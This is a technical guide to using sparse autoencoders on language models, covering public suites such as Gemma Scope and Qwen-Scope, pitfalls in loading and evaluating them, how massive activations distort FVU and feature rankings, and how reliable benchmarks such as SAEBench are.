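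Small teams save compute by leaving out some of the choices. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) trained two SAEs and a transcoder on each of 18 layers of a Gemma model, which took about a week on Google's TPU chips, and did not try different levels of sparsity. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) covers many designs and six levels of L0, with 30 SAEs for each of three language models. The 30 for Gemma 2 2B took about 17 hours to train on two GPUs, with roughly 500 million tokens each. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) has 54 SAEs per model, from 6 designs, 3 widths and 3 levels of sparsity, but trained each on only about 74 million tokens. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) tries to remove the choice of sparsity by training a single SAE that works at several values of L0.

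### Other public suites

Most researchers use SAEs that somebody else has trained. Besides the two Gemma Scope releases, the main suites include Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which covers seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and compares it with the others. All five cover every layer:

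| Suite | Language models | Sites | Activation function | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | TopK | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | JumpReLU | Google's own |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, base and chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | JumpReLU | Google's own; public prompts for chat |
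| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, mostly base | Residual stream | TopK | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct suite | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention, MLP | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, offers fewer choices for each language model than Gemma Scope 2. It has two SAEs per layer, and its seven models have 272 layers in total, which makes 544 SAEs. Each SAE for Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, and an activation has 4,096 dimensions, so the encoder and decoder together have about 537 million weights. The 72 SAEs for that model have about 39 billion weights, almost five times as many as the model itself.

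For five of the seven models, the two SAEs on a layer have the same width and differ only in L0, which is 50 or 100. The other two models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. On each of their layers, one SAE has a width of 32K and an L0 of 50, and the other has a width of 128K and an L0 of 100. If a feature appears in only one of these SAEs, a researcher can't tell whether the width or the L0 is responsible. Comparing suites raises the same problem, because they usually differ in language model, activation function and training text at once.

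## Loading a trained autoencoder and checking that it works

A downloaded SAE is a set of weight matrices that will process any vector of the right length. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions at every layer, so an SAE trained on layer 12 also runs on layer 5, or on the chat version of the model, without an error message. Researchers need to give the SAE the kind of activations it was trained on, then measure L0, FVU and delta loss to check the match.

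### Model, layer and site

SAELens, an open-source Python library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, can train SAEs and load existing ones. It loads SAEs from its registry, which includes Gemma Scope, and any SAE trained with SAELens that is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other formats need a custom loader.

To load an SAE, the user supplies a release name and an identifier such as "layer_12/width_16k/canonical". The SAE's metadata includes the language model's name, the context size and the hook name, which identifies the point in the model that the activations come from. SAELens' *Usage Guide* warns that hook names in TransformerLens, the interpretability library that SAELens works with most closely, differ from those in Hugging Face's software.

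Layer numbers can easily be off by one. McDougall and colleagues count from zero, so layer 0 is the first transformer block. Hugging Face's list of hidden states also starts at zero, but its first entry is the embedding, so entry 12 holds the output of layer 11. The activations must also come from the right site within the layer. The MLP SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 take the MLP's output after a normalisation step. The output before that step has the right length but the wrong scale. The attention SAEs take the heads' outputs before the final linear map.

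The exact L0 of a Gemma Scope 2 SAE is in the config.json file that comes with it, and can't be determined from the name alone. On the model card, McDougall and colleagues give the "large" L0 setting as 60 to 150, while *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls the top setting "big" and gives 90 to 150. The technical paper lists numerical targets instead, which are 10, 50 and 150 for the larger selection on four layers. Widths also have two names, since "256k" and "262k" both mean 262,144 features.

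The card for the 4B chat model has mistakes too. It describes one folder as holding SAEs for the 270M base model, and its sample code requests layer 12 from a folder that, according to the paper, covers layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

### Scaling, biases and precision

By default, TransformerLens processes a model's weights while loading it, which changes the activations. Most SAEs were trained on raw activations, so SAELens recommends loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing` instead.

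Some training runs rescale the activations. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues divided them by a fixed number to give them a mean squared length of one, because raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. After training, they built this scaling into the SAE's weights, so users should supply raw activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 instead required Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan to centre and normalise each activation before testing them for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. SAELens' *Training SAEs* describes the normalize_activations setting, which records the method used for SAEs made with SAELens.

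Wrong scaling usually changes L0. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a dot product of 3 with an activation, a bias of −1 and a threshold of 1. Its encoder output is 2, so it is on. If the activation is half its proper size, the dot product is 1.5 and the output is 0.5, so the feature is off. Activations that are too small therefore tend to lower L0, and activations that are too large tend to raise it. If no feature fires, the reconstruction is the decoder's offset, which typically puts FVU near 1. A TopK SAE keeps its $k$ strongest features at any scale, so wrong scaling can be detected only from FVU and delta loss.

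Bias conventions also vary. Some SAEs subtract the decoder's offset from the activation before encoding it:

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i$$

McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs this way, then replaced each $b_i$ with $b_i - \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$, so that users can skip the subtraction. Code that still subtracts $\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ shifts each feature's encoder output by the same amount on every token. Some features then fire far too often and others hardly ever, and FVU rises.

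Numerical precision matters most for very large activations. The float16 format cannot hold numbers above 65,504, while bfloat16 covers a far wider range but keeps fewer significant digits. When Delisle and Tan ablated 50 features of Qwen-2.5-7B together, the calculation overflowed in float16, and they had to repeat it in bfloat16. An overflow is easy to spot because the loss comes out as infinite or "not a number". Rounding errors are harder to notice, and can turn features near their thresholds on or off.

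### Measuring L0, FVU and delta loss

A useful first check is whether the SAE is attached to the language model correctly. SAELens has an option that adds the reconstruction error back to the reconstruction, which restores the original activation. With this option on, the language model's loss should stay the same apart from rounding. If it changes, the SAE is probably attached incorrectly.

The researcher then turns the option off and measures L0, FVU and delta loss on text from outside the SAE's training data, following the publisher's procedure as closely as possible. The Gemma Scope 2 procedure uses sequences of 1,024 tokens and excludes padding, start-of-text and end-of-text tokens from the averages. Padding positions contain no text, so including them makes all three numbers depend on how much padding is in a batch.

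An exact match with the published values is unlikely, because the publisher's text is often private. Delisle and Tan measured 24 SAEs from the original Gemma Scope on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. L0 ranged from 3% below to 18% above the value in the SAE's name. The layer 12 SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features and a named L0 of 82 had a measured L0 of 81.5 and an FVU of 0.206. Names without numbers are less precise. The lowest target L0 in the Gemma Scope 2 paper is 10, but the "small" SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested on Gemma 3 1B had an L0 of 20 to 24.

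A wrong layer is harder to recognise from one measurement, because neighbouring layers have similar residual streams and an SAE that is off by one layer may still reconstruct fairly well. A quick test is to measure FVU on the layers just before and after as well, since FVU should be lowest on the layer the SAE was trained on.

Sometimes an SAE's published numbers already show that it isn't sparse, and loading it correctly won't change that. A Hugging Face card titled *SAE*, for an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2, gives an L0 of 3,058.6 out of 6,144 features. The SAE therefore uses about four times as many active features as the activation has dimensions (768).

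### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers write them into the residual stream. They help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from other positions.

A handful of such tokens can dominate the statistics of a whole dataset. Delisle and Tan studied ten language models, usually at the middle layer, and calculated the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most. It accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is this share, FVU splits into two parts:

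$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so when $w$ is close to 1, the total is tiny no matter how badly they reconstruct the rest. SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

FVU therefore depends heavily on which tokens a researcher includes. Delisle and Tan changed only this, using public SAEs:

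| SAE | Tokens in the measurement | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | All, in 128-token passages | 0.024 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | All except the first, in 128-token passages | 0.040 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | All, in 512-token passages | 0.063 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | All, in 2,049-token passages | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 7 | All | 1.021 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 7 | All except the 0.8% with extreme activations | 0.240 |
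| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | All | 0.225 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | All except the 0.8% with extreme activations | 0.329 |

In longer passages, first positions make up a smaller share of the tokens, so they inflate the variance less. FVU outside PC1 stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 in all the Pythia measurements, so we can learn almost nothing about the SAE from the fivefold difference in total FVU.

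The Qwen SAEs come from Qwen-Scope, which removed extreme activations before training. When the measurement includes those activations, the layer 7 SAE looks worse than always predicting the mean, while the layer 18 SAE looks better than it does on ordinary tokens.

Delta loss can also get worse, because the language model depends on its massive activations. Holding the PC1 part of the activations at its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. Delisle and Tan also trained an SAE on GPT-2 activations, excluding the extreme ones. On ordinary tokens, its FVU was 0.093, about the same as a standard SAE's 0.094. When its reconstructions replaced every activation, the language model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. With an SAE trained this way, it makes sense to keep the original activations at the extreme positions.

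Excluding the first token isn't always enough. When the input to Llama 3.1 8B begins with the usual start-of-text token, excluding the first position cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. When the input lacks that token, excluding the first position still leaves PC1's share at 91%.

### How massive activations distort feature rankings

Researchers often look for important features by ablating each one and ranking them by how much the language model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan tested whether the top-ranked features are the same in SAEs that differ only in random seed. They trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64 on 5 million WikiText tokens, usually with five seeds per language model. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction in another SAE.

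In GPT-2, 46.6% of all working features were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important were. This is because different sets of features can reconstruct the same massive activation. For example, suppose a massive activation has a value of 60 along PC1 and 0 along a second direction. One feature pointing along PC1 can reconstruct it with a strength of 60. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also reconstruct it, with strengths of 50 each. They add (30, 40) and (30, −40), and the parts outside PC1 cancel.

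The TopK loss is the same for the single feature and the cancelling pair as long as enough active features are available, so different seeds can learn different sets of features. Ablating one of the pair breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error in an unrelated direction. In four of the models, removing only the part of a feature outside PC1 caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. An L1 penalty is lower for the single feature, whose strength is 60, than for the pair, whose strengths sum to 100. ReLU SAEs with this penalty shared at least 95% of their top 50 features in every model tested.

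For existing SAEs, Delisle and Tan recommend leaving a feature out of the ranking if its decoder direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.1 with PC1 (a squared cosine of at least 0.01). In GPT-2, this removes 2.26% of working features. The mean ablation effect of the top 50 features falls from 0.0966 to 0.0130 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss), and the share of them that recurs in another SAE rises from 5.5% to 77.5%. Most of the apparent importance in the original ranking therefore came from features that another training run would not reproduce.

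The filtered ranking was also more useful in practice. The researchers chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and tried to use them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are" to fit an edited subject. Features from the original ranking never succeeded in either model, while those from the filtered ranking succeeded 9.0% of the time in GPT-2 and 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B.

The threshold is low enough that a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would exceed it about 0.6% of the time, so the filter probably removes some features that align with PC1 only by chance. The filter matters less for some models. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the top 50 were shared before filtering and 96% afterwards, and success on the "is" and "are" task barely changed. The SAEs in these ranking experiments were small, with 3,072 features for GPT-2. Still, the filter is worth applying before making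 a shortlist, because it needs no retraining, only a sample of activations to calculate PC1.

### Using a base-model SAE on a chat or fine-tuned model

Further training changes a language model's activations, so an SAE trained on the base model might not fit the chat version. According to McDougall and colleagues, results from Kissane and colleagues (2024) suggest that SAEs usually keep their reconstruction quality and interpretable features when moved from base to chat models. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs adapted to the Gemma 3 chat models, so users of those models don't need to rely on this transfer.

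There is less evidence for other kinds of fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) further trained three small instruction-tuned models with each of six methods that use preference data. They applied the original model's SAE to the new versions and followed one feature per model. One method, ORPO, sharply reduced the feature's strength in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, but it also damaged both models. Llama's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12. The feature may have weakened because the SAE no longer fitted the model, or because the model had stopped using the concept.

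The SAEs themselves are also doubtful. The learning rate was planned to rise to its full value over 100 steps, but training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 takes only about 98. Sinha and colleagues also give the SAEs' width as 4,096, but two of the features they follow are numbered 6,910 and 15,132.

A researcher with a fine-tuned model can measure the autoencoder's FVU and delta loss on both the original and the fine-tuned model, with the same text, including text in the chat format. If both measures are much higher on the fine-tuned model, a feature that stops firing there is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

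### What to record

Anyone repeating a result needs to know about all of these choices. A record for one SAE might look like this:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Language model | Full name, such as google/gemma-3-4b-it, with its revision and numerical precision |
| SAE | Release, identifier and revision, with the width and L0 from its configuration file |
| Location | Layer, counting from zero, site and hook name |
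| Inputs | Any scaling, centring or bias subtraction |
| Text | Dataset, number of tokens, passage length, and treatment of start-of-text, padding and extreme tokens |
| Measurements | L0, FVU and delta loss, next to the published values |
| Feature ranking | Whether it excludes features aligned with PC1, and at what threshold |
| Software | Versions of SAELens, TransformerLens and PyTorch |

The same line of code can behave differently after an update. Before version 6, SAELens' main loading function returned the SAE, its configuration and a list of feature frequencies. It now returns only the SAE, but the sample code on the Gemma Scope 2 card is still written for the old behavior. "Version 6" is not precise enough to identify a release, since piwheels' *sae-lens* lists version 6.0.0 on 14 July 2025 and version 6.3.0 four days later. For Gemma 3, SAELens relies on a beta release of TransformerLens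 3, whose commands may still change.

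## Choosing among autoencoders by their benchmark scores

A researcher with several SAEs for the same layer has to pick one. People who release SAEs usually report L0 and some measure of reconstruction, and benchmarks add scores for tasks such as classifying text with a few features. These scores help rule out bad SAEs and choose one for a particular task, but they are much weaker evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a language model uses.

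### Comparing reconstruction at the same L0 and width

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0. They train several SAEs of each design at different levels of sparsity and draw a curve through the points for each design. Comparing just one SAE of each design can be misleading, because reconstruction improves as L0 increases, whatever the design.

Suppose design A has SAEs with an FVU of 0.23 at an L0 of 40 and 0.19 at an L0 of 80, and an SAE of design B has an FVU of 0.20 at an L0 of 60. By FVU alone, B's SAE looks better than A's first and worse than its second. Interpolating between A's two SAEs gives an FVU of about 0.21 at an L0 of 60, so B is slightly better at that L0.

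Width has to match too, since a wider SAE has more directions to choose from. As an extreme case, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each one, yet explain nothing. They also trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training text could not affect the comparison.

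### The eight measures in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The full set takes about 110 minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card for SAEs with 16,000 features, after about two and a half hours of preparation. The table gives the results for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which have about 65,000 features:

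| Measure | What it computes | Leading design | L0 that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the language model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation | BatchTopK, at low L0 | High |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a feature predicts where it fires | Little difference | Low |
| Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only one, two or five features | Matryoshka; ReLU above an L0 of 200 | Moderate |
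| Absorption | How much of a first-letter concept specific features have taken over from the general one | Matryoshka | High |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact about a city or person and leaves others alone | Matryoshka | High |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few features removes a classifier's bias | Matryoshka | Moderate |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one category's features harms only that category's classifier | Matryoshka | High |
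| Unlearning | How far suppressing features lowers accuracy on questions about dangerous biology without harming other subjects | No clear leader | Varies |

Loss recovered is a rescaled version of delta loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the language model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace it. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 12.5, loss recovered is 0.97. Replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros raises the loss so much that even a mediocre SAE can score close to 1, so delta loss (0.3 here) is easier to interpret.

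For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a text's language or a person's profession. They picked the features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a classifier on those features alone.

SCR starts from a deliberately biased classifier. The training set contains only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier trained to tell the professions apart also learns to use gender. The researchers ablate the features most closely tied to gender and test the classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest possible improvement. If ablation raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 0.95, the score is 0.5.

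TPP uses a separate classifier for each of several categories, such as accountants, architects and dentists. If ablating the accountant features lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 0.30 and the others' by an average of 0.05, the score is 0.25. For both measures, the main results come from ablating 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect.

RAVEL tests the language model's output after an edit to the SAE's features. The SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a training procedure selects which feature strengths to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the target fact changes (cause) and how often other facts stay the same (isolation), so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. A supervised method that also learns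 its own directions reached 0.87.

### Where the rankings disagree

Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures at L0s of roughly 40 to 200, although their reconstruction was worse than that of TopK and BatchTopK. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. A design that improves reconstruction therefore does not necessarily separate concepts better. The Matryoshka advantage often vanished above an L0 of 200, and on Pythia-160M there was no advantage on SCR.

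Wider SAEs also score better on some measures and worse on others. Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 features improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell for most designs. The public Gemma Scope SAEs, with up to a million features, show the same pattern. Some of the decline in the benchmark's own SAEs may come from undertraining, because the widest ones were trained on no more text than the narrowest.

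Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and advise against combining the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

A ranking can also depend on how well the SAEs were trained. In the first release of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in newer designs. After they improved their training method, they found the most absorption in ReLU SAEs. They think a large share of dead features caused the earlier result.

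### How large a difference has to be

David Chanin, who worked on SAEBench, later audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He first scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the benchmark's random seed. From the spread $s$ of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can separate them with 95% confidence, which is about $3.93\,s$:

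| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes measure is a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The TPP threshold is almost as large as the score.

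These thresholds cover only the noise in the benchmark, and retraining an SAE adds more. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the designs clearly: four reconstruction measures, RAVEL, and sae-probes with one or five features. On nine others, including several settings of SCR and TPP, a different design scored best with each seed.

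SCR and TPP had more serious problems, and Chanin recommends using neither. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He also tested both metrics on artificial data with known concepts, where he could build a perfect SAE by hand. With ten features ablated, this perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP scores barely correlated with how well an SAE had learned the true directions.

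This removes two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs lead. Of the other three, RAVEL and sparse probing passed most of the checks, and Chanin did not audit absorption because that measure tests for one specific failure.

Sparse probing is also limited, because SAEs that differ greatly can all get near-perfect scores. On the artificial data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at recognising single concepts from 16 features, but the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

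### Autoencoders trained on random language models

One way to find out what a good score means is to train an SAE on a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so a word never had the same representation twice.

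Automated interpretability scores, computed for 100 features per SAE, were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was often similar too.

Heap and colleagues found that the features of trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models this spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, because many features fired on just one or a few tokens. These features are easy to describe, so they get high interpretability scores. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and an SAE can learn to recognise these vectors even though the network has learned nothing about language.

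Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using TopK SAEs with 16,000 features trained on 100 million tokens. They also found only slightly higher interpretability scores on the trained model than on the random one. Sparse probing and SCR showed a much clearer difference between the models. On the random model, the SAE's features did about as well as single coordinates of the residual stream, or worse. Part of the gap comes from the language models themselves, since a classifier using the entire residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. TPP was higher on the random model, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that the two scores are hard to compare because TPP's classifiers start from a lower accuracy on that model.

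An interpretability score alone is poor evidence that a language model has learned anything complex. Sparse probing is better evidence, provided the researcher also reports a trivial baseline's score.

### Synthetic tests with known concepts

Artificial data allows a more direct test, because the researcher knows which directions the SAE should find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random concept directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 concepts present at a time. They gave the SAEs 3,200 features and an L0 of 20. They counted a concept as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some decoder direction.

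When all 3,200 concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. In a second test, some concepts were thousands of times more common than others, as is likely in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts while the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

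The test is hard because the concepts' directions overlap. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about plus or minus 0.1. With 20 concepts present, the overlaps add up to noise nearly half as large as a typical concept's strength. An encoder that only compared the activation with every true direction would find dozens of absent concepts that looked as strong as the ones present. But TopK succeeded on the same data when the concepts were equally common, so overlap alone can't explain why the other designs failed.

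Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features. But BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch, and this difference is small for such a large gap in results. Training settings that happened to suit TopK could also explain the gap.

A newer benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), gives a different ranking. It uses 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, designed to be more like those expected in language. Some are common and many are rare. Most belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept can occur only alongside its more general parent. There are also weak correlations between concepts. The SAEs have only 4,096 features because the paper assumes that real SAEs also have too few to represent every concept.

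Here Matryoshka SAEs recovered the concepts best, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK did about equally well. The best average F1 for detecting concepts was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained with the correct answers. No design recovered every concept, even though the data consists entirely of sparse sums, which SAEs are built to decompose.

Another design, matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but recovered concepts poorly. A researcher who compared designs only by their reconstruction curves would have picked it. Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its features got worse, because it used accidental overlaps between directions.

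Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, and the order was reversed. At an L0 of 20, the average best match between true and learned directions was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The two teams scored recovery differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each learned direction to a different concept, while Korznikov and colleagues took the closest match even if it had already been used. Their training settings may also have differed. Until someone explains the reversal, synthetic tests provide much weaker evidence for any ranking of designs than for the claim that an autoencoder can have good reconstruction but poor recovery.

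### Partly random autoencoders

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of SAE with limits on what training could change. The first has fixed random decoder directions. The second has fixed random encoder weights, so training can adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which features fire. In the third, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If benchmark scores reflect learned concepts, ordinary SAEs should beat all three by a wide margin.

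The summary of the paper reports scores of 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for trained ones on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing, which is the RAVEL score. These figures come from different baselines. The SAE with restricted directions provides the first and third, and the one with a frozen decoder provides the second. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160, show more variation:

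| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.80 of its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

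The frozen decoder in this table is only partly random, because its directions follow the overall spread of real activations. Drawing them uniformly from all possible directions instead lowers explained variance to 0.430 and the sparse probing score to 0.669.

Several of these gaps look small only because the scores don't start at zero. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single coordinate of the residual stream scores about 0.65 on sparse probing at this layer. The restricted decoder and the frozen encoder score no higher than that, while the fully trained SAE scores about 0.07 higher. On layer 19, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing. An edit that did nothing would score about the same, so that comparison can't show whether training helps.

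Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with three seeds on three layers of two language models. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 tests of sparse probing, and 20 of 30 tests of causal editing. The baselines came close on several scores, but it is too strong to say that they matched the fully trained SAEs.

Sparse probing and interpretability scores also depend on when features fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trainable encoder, so an SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer control for these two scores. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among more than 70,000 random features, some will still match a concept by chance.

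### Is a direction within cosine 0.8 of a random one still random?

The near-tie on causal editing depends on the restricted decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this decoder can't have learned real concepts, because the chance that a given concept lies within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting points is below $10^{-315}$. That calculation shows that no feature can point exactly at a given concept, but a feature can still turn a long way towards one.

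Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the random start and $\mathbf{t}$ the concept's direction, both of length one. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the two are almost certainly close to a right angle. Training can then move the feature to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

This direction has length one and a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, so it satisfies the restriction. Its cosine with the concept is 0.6, almost 30 times the typical cosine of about 0.02 between random directions in this space.

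On its own, such a feature would reconstruct the concept badly, explaining only 36% of its squared length. Several can work together, because their random parts point different ways and partly cancel. The sum of four features that all lean towards the same concept has a cosine of about 0.83 with it:

$$\frac{4 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(4 \times 0.6)^2 + 4 \times 0.8^2}} \approx 0.83$$

With 160 active features per token, the SAE has room for such groups.

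The objection therefore holds against the claim that nearly random directions edit facts as well as learned ones. The results under stricter limits also support the objection. At a limit of 0.90, the highest possible cosine with an unrelated concept is 0.44, and at 0.95 it is 0.31. Even 0.31 is about 15 times the typical chance value, so none of the restricted decoders is a random baseline. The causal editing score falls from 0.728 to 0.712 at 0.90 and 0.681 at 0.95, and to 0.554 when the decoder can't move at all.

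The experiment could still be informative if we subtracted each feature's random starting direction, leaving only what training added. If what remains resembles the directions of a fully trained SAE, the restricted SAE has learned the same concepts in a clumsier form. Otherwise, the original argument is stronger than the geometry suggests.

Other evidence supports the broader warning without relying on this baseline. In the synthetic tests, autoencoders reconstructed the data well but recovered few of the true concepts. Autoencoders trained on random language models also scored well on interpretability, although there was little to interpret.

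### A procedure for choosing

The publisher's advice is a sensible default. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind suggests a residual-stream SAE with a width of 64k or 256k and a medium L0 (30 to 60). If a layer only has SAEs with target L0s of 10 and 100, the higher target is safer for general use because it falls within the L0 range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend.

The next step is to check the measure closest to the task:

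| Task | Measure to check first |
|---|---|
| Finding one feature for a known concept | sae-probes with one feature |
| Catching every case of a concept | Absorption, and the share of labelled cases the feature misses |
| Changing one fact without side effects | RAVEL, with cause and isolation reported separately |
| Replacing activations while tracing an answer | Delta loss |
| Browsing features to see what is there | Automated interpretability |

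If two SAEs' scores differ by less than the smallest reliable difference, the scores are no reason to prefer either. Testing SAEs on a few dozen labelled examples from the researcher's own task is often more informative than a general score, especially for a layer or language model that the benchmark doesn't cover.

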